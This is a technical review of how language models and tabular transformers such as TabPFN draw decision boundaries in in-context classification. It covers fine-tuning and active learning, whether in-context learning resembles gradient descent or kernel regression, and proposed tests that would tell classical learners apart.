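A researcher can also smooth the boundary without changing any weights, by giving the model better examples. Zhao and colleagues tried active learning, which uses the model's uncertainty to choose which points to label next. They started with 32 examples and mapped the whole grid. They then picked well-separated points where the model's two label probabilities were closest to equal, and added them to the prompt with their labels. They repeated this until the prompt had 256 examples.

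The resulting boundaries were smoother and more accurate than those from the same number of randomly chosen examples. To see why, suppose the examples lie on a line and the label changes somewhere between 0 and 1. With ten random examples, the gap between the closest examples on either side of the change averages about 0.18. If each new example instead goes in the middle of the remaining gap, ten examples reduce the gap to about 0.001.

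Zhao and colleagues labelled the new points with a logistic regression they had trained on a larger dataset until it was perfectly accurate. The language model therefore received correct labels where it was least certain. This is a reasonable way to simulate an expert who can label any point on request. As a practical method, it would be pointless if such a logistic regression were already available, and less effective if the expert made mistakes near the boundary.

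Active learning also does little to explain the irregularity. The model's inductive bias stays the same, but the chosen examples leave fewer points whose labels depend on it. Adding examples on both sides of the true line would improve a 1-nearest-neighbour boundary as well.

### Training a model to expect smooth functions

Fine-tuning can also target a model's bias towards certain kinds of function, rather than the shape of a boundary. In *In-Context Function Learning in Large Language Models*, Akata and colleagues trained Qwen models on smooth functions of one input drawn from a Gaussian process with a squared exponential kernel and a length scale of 8. The untuned models' predictions were least likely under this kernel.

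Supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning both brought the model's error on new functions closer to that of Gaussian process regression. Supervised fine-tuning taught the model to reproduce the correct answer token by token. Reinforcement learning had the model generate several answers and rewarded it for answers numerically close to the correct one.

The table gives the average log-likelihood of each model's predictions under the target kernel, before training and after 2,000 steps. Values closer to zero are better. The rough functions come from the Matérn kernel with $\nu = 1/2$.

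| Model and test functions | Before training | Supervised | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, smooth | −6,390 | −3,830 | −3,990 |
| 8B, rough | −5,030 | −5,980 | −3,780 |
| 14B, smooth | −3,500 | −3,690 | −3,320 |
| 14B, rough | −3,310 | −5,750 | −3,220 |

Supervised tuning and reinforcement learning both made the 8B model's predictions on smooth functions much more likely. On rough functions, supervised tuning made its predictions less likely, while reinforcement learning still improved them. Akata and colleagues conclude that the model partly memorised the training functions under supervised tuning and generalised better with reinforcement learning.

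The results for the 14B model are more mixed. Supervised tuning slightly lowered its score under the target kernel, even on smooth functions, but raised it under kernels with length scales from 1 to 6. The contrast between the two methods also may not hold for other models. When Akata and colleagues repeated the training with Llama-3.1-8B, both methods made its predictions more likely under every kernel, for both smooth and rough functions.

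One possible reason for the difference is that the reinforcement learning reward depends on how close an answer is to the correct number, while token-by-token training doesn't measure this. If the correct answer is 0.300, the reward is −0.001 for 0.299 and −0.600 for 0.900. Learning to get close to the right number may help on many kinds of function.

More accurate predictions can raise the score even if the model hasn't come to expect smoother functions. The effect is largest for smooth kernels, because their predictive distributions are narrow. In the earlier example, where the standard deviation is 0.1 for the smooth kernel and 0.5 for the rough one, reducing an error from 0.3 to 0.1 raises the smooth kernel's score by 4.0 and the rough kernel's by 0.16. Akata and colleagues attribute Llama's improvement to less noisy predictions.

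The training also didn't make the target kernel the best description of the model. After supervised tuning, the 8B model's predictions on smooth functions scored −27.6 under a length scale of 1, compared with −3,830 under the length scale of 8 used in training. The training clearly changed the predictions, but we can't tell from these scores how much of the change was in the model's inductive bias. Akata and colleagues studied regression, so we don't know whether the tuned models would have smoother classification boundaries.

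### Transformers trained from scratch

All the models discussed so far were pretrained on large amounts of text. Zhao and colleagues also trained small transformers from scratch on synthetic classification tasks, with coordinates supplied as numbers. These models had 0.1 million to 9.7 million parameters, and Llama-3-8B is about 800 times the size of the largest. Their boundaries on the half-moon task were smooth, and the smaller models generalised better than the larger ones.

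Theoretical work is consistent with this. *In-context classification* (2026) analyses a simplified transformer that learns to solve new logistic regression problems from its prompt. With enough training data and a long enough prompt, the transformer's logits approach those of an ideal Bayesian learner. *Implicit Statistical Inference in Transformers* reports that transformers trained on both linear and nonlinear problems learned to approximate the best possible statistics for telling two classes apart.

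Prior-data fitted networks apply this approach to real tables. *Interpretable Machine Learning for TabPFN* (Rundel, Kobialka and colleagues, 2024) describes the two stages. First, the designers write a program that generates random datasets, and they train a transformer to predict held-out labels in each one. TabPFN trained on about 10 million datasets. Second, the network classifies a new table without changing its weights.

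The designers set the prior when they write the program that generates the datasets, and an ideally trained network would make the best possible predictions for datasets from that prior. Suppose 90% of the generated datasets have a straight boundary and 10% have a circular one, and a new set of examples is three times as probable under a circle as under a straight line. The odds in favour of a straight boundary are then 9 to 3, a probability of 75%, so the network should predict red with a probability of 75% at a point that is red under the straight boundary and blue under the circular one. If the designers had generated equal numbers of each, the odds would be 1 to 3, and the same architecture with the same examples should predict blue.

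*TabPFN* (2022), the paper that introduced the model, attributes the model's fairly smooth boundaries to the generator that makes its training data. The generator creates networks of cause and effect between variables and is weighted towards simple networks, which tend to produce regular boundaries. With many examples, the model also fits more complex functions.

Designers can also choose a rougher prior. *Fine-tuned In-Context Learning Transformers are Excellent Tabular Data Classifiers* (2024) describes TabForest, a transformer trained on datasets generated by decision trees. On an electricity dataset with two features, it could produce more complex boundaries than TabPFN. Fine-tuning on that dataset made both models' boundaries more complex, the opposite of what happened when Zhao and colleagues tuned Llama on synthetic tasks. Training therefore moves the boundary towards whatever structure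 the training data contain, smooth or not. According to *TabICLv2* (2026), Mitra's training mixes datasets from causal networks and tree ensembles to control the model's decision boundaries better.

*Shaping the Prior* (2026) compares three such generators while keeping the architecture fixed, and measures how well a linear classifier can predict the right answer from the network's activations. The classifier performed near the low baseline on an untrained network with the same architecture.

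### TabPFN on toy datasets

Choosing the prior does not guarantee that a network will behave as its designers intended. In *What exactly has TabPFN learned to do?*, a 2024 blog post revised the following year, McCarter (2025) tested TabPFN on datasets small enough to make odd behaviour obvious.

The simplest dataset had one red point at −1 and one green point at +1. Logistic regression would give a probability that rises steadily from one side to the other. TabPFN's curve was lopsided, with a small wiggle between the points, and its predictions became less certain again beyond each point. Adding copies of only the red point made red more likely on the left, as expected, but also made green more likely on the right. TabPFN also showed no sign of recognising repeating patterns of red and green. The more cycles the examples contained, the closer its predictions came to 50%.

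McCarter then tested TabPFN on a plane with one example of each class. A single run divided the plane into disconnected patches that made little sense. Ensembling, which averages many runs with the features and class labels in different orders, markedly improved the predictions. With 32 runs, the predictions closely resembled those of 1-nearest-neighbour, especially when the points were randomly spaced.

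McCarter concludes that the ensemble has learned to act as a 1-nearest-neighbour classifier in this setting. With only one example per class, however, many other classifiers produce the same decision boundaries. For instance, assigning each query to the class with the closest average is identical to 1-nearest-neighbour here. Using two or three examples per class would start to distinguish these methods.

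The disconnected patches result partly from how TabPFN encodes classes. In *EquiTabPFN*, Arbel, Salinas and Hutter (2025) followed up McCarter's test by giving TabPFN nine points in a square grid, each with its own class, and mapping its predictions for 900 queries. When they numbered the classes differently, the regions changed shape, much as swapping "Foo" and "Bar" had changed the predictions of the Llama models. When they retrained TabPFN, this sensitivity declined slowly but never disappeared.

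Their solution was a transformer trained on the same kind of synthetic data but designed so that renumbering the classes cannot change its regions. Standard TabPFN would need to average over every possible numbering to guarantee this, which for nine classes means 362,880 runs. The architecture therefore affects the boundary, though it doesn't force the boundary to be irregular.

Ensembling may also help by averaging out erratic predictions. *TabPFN Unleashed* (2025) found that ensembling reduces the variance of TabPFN's predictions but can increase their bias (systematic error), whereas fine-tuning reduced the bias.

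When McCarter repeated the tests on the next version of the model, TabPFN-v2, it behaved worse on the one- and two-dimensional datasets, and its probability curves were bumpy. By default, this version adds a "fingerprint" to each row so that it can distinguish duplicates. It computes the fingerprint with a hash function, whose output changes unpredictably when the input changes slightly. That could cause the bumps, and switching the fingerprints off would be a simple test.

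Yet TabPFN-v2's ensemble was more than 99% accurate on parity, where the label depends on whether a row of zeros and ones contains an odd number of ones. The rows had ten digits, and the model was given 127 examples, about 12% of all possible rows. Changing any one digit reverses the label, so if all the remaining rows were available as examples, 1-nearest-neighbour would get every query wrong, because the closest rows would all have the opposite label. TabPFN's resemblance to nearest neighbours on the plane therefore doesn't extend to every task, at least in its second version.

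McCarter points out that these findings apply to particular released weights rather than to the method. Newer networks such as TabICLv2 have different priors and designs, so their boundaries need separate tests.

### What could still cause the irregularity

A single transformer with a smooth boundary shows that the architecture doesn't force boundaries to be irregular. The fine-tuned Llama models still receive numbers as text, split into the same tokens, so they also show that neither the text format nor the tokeniser makes a smooth boundary impossible.

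But smoother maps after training don't show why the original maps were less smooth. The synthetic tasks may have weakened habits that the Llama models had learned from text, such as comparing two numbers or copying labels along a column. Or they may have taught the models a skill they had never needed, since long lists of labelled points are rare in ordinary writing.

The small transformers differed from Llama in size, training data and input format all at once, so comparing them with Llama can't show which of these affects the boundary. Researchers could separate these factors by training several small transformers of the same design. One could receive the synthetic tasks as numbers and another the same tasks as digits in text, which would isolate the effect of input format. A third could train on ordinary text and receive the tasks only in its prompt. If the third model's boundary were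 fragmented while the second's was smooth, the training data would be responsible.

It would still be unclear which kinds of text produce a smooth boundary. Garnelo and Czarnecki did no fine-tuning, yet Claude Opus 4.6 drew mostly regular regions when it labelled many points together. Its general training may have been enough, or that training may have included similar tasks. Researchers can't check whether it did without access to the training data.

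## What a matching boundary can and cannot show

Opus 4.6 and a Gaussian process gave the same label at 91.6% of the grid points in 20 two-dimensional tasks. There are three different claims that someone might base on this result:

- On these tasks and at these points, the two mostly give the same labels.
- On new datasets, they would mostly give the same labels too.
- The language model computes its labels in the way that a Gaussian process does.

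The agreement score directly measures the match on these points. Whether the match carries over to new datasets seems to depend on the data. Opus 4.6's resemblance to distance-based learners disappeared when tables had more features. On text, GPT-4o-mini's kappa with nearest neighbours ranged from 0.86 to −0.02.

Matching labels can't establish that two systems compute them in the same way, however many datasets the labels come from. One program might find the nearest neighbour by measuring the distance to every example, while another might sort the examples into regions and skip those too far away to contain it. Apart from ties, both programs return the same label for every query on every dataset.

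### Four learners with one boundary

Two learners can also have identical maps on one dataset and differ on the next. Suppose the examples are numbers on a line, with blue at 1 and 3 and red at 5 and 7. Compare 1-nearest-neighbour and a linear support vector machine with two other learners:

- A nearest-average classifier picks the class whose average is closer.
- A bell-curve classifier fits a normal distribution to each class, using the mean and standard deviation of its examples, and picks the class whose curve is higher at the query.

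All four put the boundary at 4 and agree on all other numbers, so no grid of queries could tell them apart. We can now move the red example from 7 to 11.

| Learner | Boundary before the move | Boundary after the move | Label at −3 after the move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1-nearest-neighbour | 4 | 4 | blue |
| Linear support vector machine | 4 | 4 | blue |
| Nearest average | 4 | 5 | blue |
| Bell curve | 4 | 4.0 and −1.5 | red |

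The red average moves from 6 to 8, which shifts the nearest-average boundary to 5. A query at 4.5 would reveal the difference.

The bell-curve classifier is harder to tell apart from 1-nearest-neighbour. Within the range of a grid map, from 1 to 11, the two disagree only between 3.995 and 4. The larger disagreement is below −1.5, well outside the data. There the bell-curve classifier's red curve is higher than its blue one, because it is now three times as wide and falls away more slowly.

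1-nearest-neighbour and the support vector machine still agree everywhere. To tell them apart, we could move the blue example from 1 to 9, between the two red ones. 1-nearest-neighbour would then have a second blue region from 7 to 10, while the support vector machine can draw only one boundary.

### Gradient descent and kernel regression

The dispute over how in-context learning works is about computation, so boundary maps can only contribute indirectly. One theory is that a transformer internally does something equivalent to gradient descent, the usual way to train a neural network. Gradient descent repeatedly adjusts a network's weights to reduce its error on the examples. The transformer's own weights stay fixed, but according to the theory, its activations represent a smaller model that each layer improves a little.

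Akyürek and colleagues (2022) and von Oswald and colleagues (2023) showed that this is possible by choosing suitable transformer weights by hand. Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, describe the von Oswald construction. One simplified attention layer has the same effect as one step of gradient descent on a linear model $W$:

$$W_{\text{new}} = W - \frac{\eta}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(Wx_i - y_i)\,x_i^\top,$$

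where $N$ is the number of examples and $\eta$ sets the size of the step.

Han, Wang and colleagues proposed a different theory in *Explaining emergent in-context learning as kernel regression* (2023). In its standard form, kernel regression predicts a weighted average of the examples' labels, with more weight on examples similar to the query:

$$f(x) = \frac{\sum_i k(x, x_i)\,y_i}{\sum_i k(x, x_i)}.$$

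This resembles attention, which also weights the parts of the prompt.

Kernel regression can easily make the same predictions as another learner. On the five-point dataset from the start of this report, kernel regression with a radial basis function and a length scale of 1 predicts blue at (1.1, 2.1) and red at (2, 2.5). The decision tree and the support vector machine made the same two predictions, though neither averages labels. With a length scale of 0.3, the prediction at (1.1, 2.1) changes to red, which matches 1-nearest-neighbour.

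Gradient descent and kernel methods also overlap mathematically. If the linear model starts at $W = 0$, its prediction after one step is

$$\frac{\eta}{N}\sum_i y_i\,(x_i \cdot x),$$

which is a sum of labels weighted by each example's similarity to the query, as measured by the inner product. Suppose (2, 1) has the label +1, (1, 3) has the label −1, and $\eta/N$ is 0.1. One step of gradient descent gives the weights (0.1, −0.2), which predict 0.1 at (3, 1). Adding up the weighted labels gives $0.1 \times (7 - 6)$, which is also 0.1. No map could show which of the two calculations a model had performed.

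However, maps can rule out simple versions of a theory. A linear model of the raw coordinates always has a straight boundary, whatever method fits it. Opus 4.6 drew mostly the right regions for circles and half-moons, so gradient descent on such a model can't be the whole explanation. Gradient descent on nonlinear features of the coordinates remains possible.

Agreement with logistic regression is also a poor test of gradient descent, although *The Alchemy of Thought* uses it as one. Logistic regression is a type of model, and gradient descent is only one way to fit it. With the usual penalty on large weights, logistic regression has a single best fit, which other methods also reach. Gradient descent on a more flexible model could also produce a boundary like that of nearest neighbours. The paper accepts that results may vary with nonlinear classifiers.

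### Evidence from inside pretrained models

Shen and colleagues distinguish two claims. The first is that some set of transformer weights can imitate gradient descent on a particular task. The second is that ordinary pretraining on text produces weights that do this on any task. The hand-made constructions support only the first. The trained models in this line of work don't establish the second, because researchers trained them directly on the kind of problem used to test them.

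Dai and colleagues (2023) studied language models pretrained on text and argued that in-context learning resembles fine-tuning the model. They compared how the model's activations changed when examples were added to the prompt with how they changed after fine-tuning on the same examples. To test whether the two changes pointed in the same direction, they used cosine similarity, which is 1 for the same direction and 0 for unrelated ones.

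*In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited* (Deutch, Magar and colleagues, 2023) repeated the comparison with the same 1.3-billion-parameter model and found that networks with random weights, which can't learn in context, had similar scores. Averaged over five datasets, the similarity of the changes in attention output was about 0.09 for both the trained and the untrained network. On a second measure, based on attention weights, the trained network did better (0.22 against 0.15), but it was clearly ahead on only three of the five datasets.

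The original attention-output measure was also misleading because Dai and colleagues rescaled the activations to the same length before subtracting them. Deutch and colleagues show that two unrelated random changes can then have a similarity of 0.25, which is higher than the average of 0.19 between in-context learning and fine-tuning.

When a model learns from examples in its prompt, each layer's output depends only on earlier layers, whereas in fine-tuning, the update to a layer also depends on later layers. A variant of gradient descent without this dependence on later layers matched in-context learning better, but the average similarity rose only from 0.10 to 0.17 on one measure and from 0.27 to 0.34 on the other.

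Shen and colleagues argue that if two algorithms are equivalent, reordering the examples must affect both equally. Standard gradient descent averages the error over all the examples, so their order doesn't affect the result, but order does affect LLaMA-7B's predictions. This is a good argument against that form of gradient descent, but it doesn't rule out a version that processes one example at a time, because that version's result depends on the order. The argument counts equally against ordinary kernel regression, which also ignores order.

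Another of their arguments is less convincing. The von Oswald construction needs more than 99.99% of the entries in the matrices that determine attention weights to be zero, and LLaMA-7B's matrices are much less sparse. But rotating the coordinate system of the activations would fill in those zeros without changing the computation.

Confavreux and colleagues compared prompting with fine-tuning, using both maps and activations as evidence. We can learn more about computation from the mismatch between their two kinds of map than we could from a match, because identical algorithms would have to produce identical maps. But the mismatch only rules out that prompting is equivalent to the fine-tuning they used, since other settings might have produced a different map.

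Fine-tuning and in-context learning differed more in their activations than in their accuracy. After fine-tuning on 200 examples per class, the activations in the middle layers collapsed into two clusters, one for each class, pointing in opposite directions. With the same examples in the prompt instead, the activations continued to vary with the input in every layer. Confavreux and colleagues conclude that in-context learning looks more like inference based on expectations from pretraining than literal gradient descent.

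By contrast, *The Alchemy of Thought* (Zhou et al., 2025) reports that rare examples influence language models more than likely ones do. This suggests that the models learn from errors, as in gradient descent, because a surprising example produces a larger error. But a Bayesian learner also changes its beliefs more after a surprising example, so the effect doesn't distinguish between the two.

Fu and colleagues (2024) argue that transformers use something closer to Newton's method than to gradient descent. Newton's method needs far fewer steps, but given enough steps on the same regression problem, both methods reach the same answer. Telling them apart requires measuring how quickly the error falls from one layer to the next, which a boundary map can't show.

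### Asking the model for its rule

An easier approach is to ask the model how it chose its labels. Garnelo and Czarnecki did this in the experiment where Opus 4.6 labelled 40 points in each two-dimensional task. They asked it to explain its rule and to write the rule as a short formula, which they ran to draw the boundary it described.

| Labels match the true pattern | Stated rule matches the true pattern | Tasks |
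|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | 6 |
| largely | no | 4 |
| no | no | 10 |

The explanations failed to match the data in 14 of the 20 tasks. In four of those, the labels were mostly right but the stated rule was wrong, which is the best evidence that the rule did not produce the labels. In the other ten, the rule and the labels were both wrong but could still have agreed with each other. The count of 14 therefore doesn't show how often the explanations misdescribed the model's behaviour. Running each formula on the 40 points and comparing the results with the model's labels would measure how often they did.

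The request for a short formula may also have been unfair. If the model labels points by their similarity to 160 examples, a short formula can only approximate what it does. Garnelo and Czarnecki call their account "behavioural, not mechanistic", and treat the model's explanations as clues rather than direct evidence of the computation.

### When the test data change

A grid map can fail to distinguish a learner that has found the true rule from one that has found a good approximation within the map's range. For example, the line $2x - 1$ stays within 0.01 of the curve $x^2$ between $x = 0.9$ and $x = 1.1$, but at $x = 3$ the line gives 5 and the curve gives 9.

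de Wynter (2025), in *Is In-Context Learning Learning?*, tested language models on data that differed from their examples by increasing amounts. The nine tasks had exact rules, such as parity or whether one string is the reverse of another. GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Mixtral and Phi-3.5 received up to 100 examples in their prompts. Each task had five test sets, one from the same distribution as the examples and four that were progressively further from it.

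De Wynter also trained nearest neighbours, a decision tree and a perceptron on five of the tasks, and reported the best of the three. The table gives accuracy in per cent. The average is for the prompt and number of examples that worked best across the language models.

| Task | Language models, average | Best language model | Best classical learner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parity | 80 | 90 | 95 (perceptron) |
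| Pattern matching | 94 | 96 | 87 (nearest neighbours) |
| Reversal | 61 | 77 | 72 (nearest neighbours) |
| Stack operations | 73 | 92 | 72 (nearest neighbours) |
| Vending machine balance | 81 | 94 | 84 (decision tree) |

The classical learner beat the language models' average on three of the five tasks, but beat the best language model only on parity. It had a large data advantage, because de Wynter trained it on 2,000 examples, but the language models had the benefit of the best prompt.

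The models' accuracy fell as the test data became less like the examples in the prompt. The decline was steepest with chain-of-thought prompts, which have the model write out intermediate steps. The average slope was −1.4 with these prompts and −0.4 with examples alone, although the slope varied widely. De Wynter concludes that in-context learning is a form of learning, but not a robust one, because it relies too much on patterns in the particular examples.

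The classical learners also became less accurate on shifted data in every task except parity, so this weakness is not unique to language models. The study compares accuracy rather than individual labels, so we can't tell from it whether the language models made the same mistakes as nearest neighbours.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Can In-Context Learning Really Generalize to Out-of-Distribution Tasks?*, tested models on a new rule rather than on points from a new range. They trained small GPT-2 models from scratch on one kind of function and tested them on another. When given examples of a quadratic function, a model trained only on linear functions had about the same error as a linear regression fitted to those examples by gradient descent. Its error rose sharply at 20 examples, where linear regression with 20 input variables also does badly. The model apparently fitted the best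 linear function it could, and more examples did not lead it to a quadratic one.

Wang and colleagues then tested the pretrained Llama-3-8B. The inputs were vectors from the model's own word embeddings, and a random linear rule gave each vector one of ten labels. Llama's accuracy stayed close to the 10% expected from guessing. It did far better when the query was an exact copy of an earlier input, so it only had to find and repeat the label. They infer that language models may be better at retrieving examples than at learning new rules.

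When examples cover a plane densely, a model can often label a query correctly by retrieving a similar one, so the boundary map looks the same whether or not the model has learned a rule. But the unfamiliar rule may not have caused Llama-3-8B's failure on word embeddings. When Confavreux and colleagues gave the model pairs of numbers, it learned linear boundaries at several different angles. Word embeddings have thousands of dimensions, and that alone could explain the failure.

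Wang and colleagues also analyse how an ideal model would choose between two kinds of function from its training, $\alpha$ and $\beta$. In a simplified linear setting, seeing the prompt changes their relative weight from $\pi_\alpha/\pi_\beta$ to

$$\frac{\pi_\alpha}{\pi_\beta}\exp(\Psi_\mu + \Psi_w).$$

The term $\Psi_w$ favours the function that fits the examples better, and $\Psi_\mu$ favours the one whose training inputs were closer to those in the prompt. If both functions fit equally well but $\Psi_\mu$ is 2, the odds still shift towards $\alpha$ by a factor of about 7. A real model with a similar bias might therefore produce a different boundary if all the points moved to another range of numbers, even with their arrangement unchanged, and a single map at one scale can't show this.

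### Tests that separate the learners

Researchers could learn more from a grid map by changing the dataset in ways that affect classical learners differently. The table gives each learner's predictions, assuming it uses the raw coordinates and its settings stay fixed.

| Learner | An outlying example moves further out | Query far outside the examples | First coordinate multiplied by 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
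| 1-nearest-neighbour | changes only where that example is or was the closest | label of the closest example | boundary changes |
| Logistic regression | whole line can shift slightly | line continues, with confidence growing on either side | no change if there is no penalty and the classes overlap |
| Linear support vector machine | no change unless the example is a support vector | line continues | boundary changes |
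| Support vector machine with a radial basis function | no change unless the example is or becomes a support vector | usually the same label in every direction | boundary changes |
| Decision tree | no change unless the example is next to a threshold | outermost rectangles continue | no change |
| Perceptron | can change anywhere | boundary continues in straight pieces | boundary can change |
| Gaussian process | change fades with distance from the example | probability returns to one half | boundary changes |

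The Gaussian process and 1-nearest-neighbour match the maps of Opus 4.6 almost equally well, and rescaling one coordinate could show which is the better match. Garnelo and Czarnecki's Gaussian processes first put both coordinates on a common scale, so multiplying one of them by 100 would not affect their labels. Their nearest-neighbour classifiers use the raw numbers, so their labels can change. Suppose a query at (0, 0) has a blue example at (2, 0) and a red one at (0, 3). The blue example is closer, but multiplying the first coordinate by 100 puts it 200 units away, and 1-nearest-neighbour then returns red.

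The language model might also match neither. For instance, Llama-3-8B's bias towards comparing the two numbers would push most of the map towards one label, because the first number would be larger almost everywhere.

When queries fall outside the range of the examples, researchers should compare probabilities as well as labels. A Gaussian process and 1-nearest-neighbour may give the same label far from the data, but only the Gaussian process becomes uncertain there. Going from 99 to 120 also adds a digit, which may change how the model splits the number into tokens. Placing the examples between 40 and 60 and the queries between 10 and 99 would avoid the extra digit.

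Moving one example has a small effect that noise could easily hide. If two 400-point maps made from the same 60 examples differ at 4% of the points, noise has changed 16 labels. Only about 14 points are likely to be closest to the moved example, either before or after the move. It would be better to label 100 queries placed close to the example, once before the move and once after.

Reordering the examples can't distinguish between most of the classical learners, because they ignore order, but it is a useful control for tests that move an example. The moved example should keep its place in the prompt, and the map should change more than it does when the examples are shuffled.

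A learner that passed all these tests would predict the model's labels on new datasets much better. To find out whether the model also computes its labels the same way as the learner, researchers would have to intervene in a model with public weights. Kernel regression, for example, predicts how the output should change if they reduce the attention to the nearest example. They should run the same experiment on an untrained network, since Deutch and colleagues found that random weights can produce similarities too.
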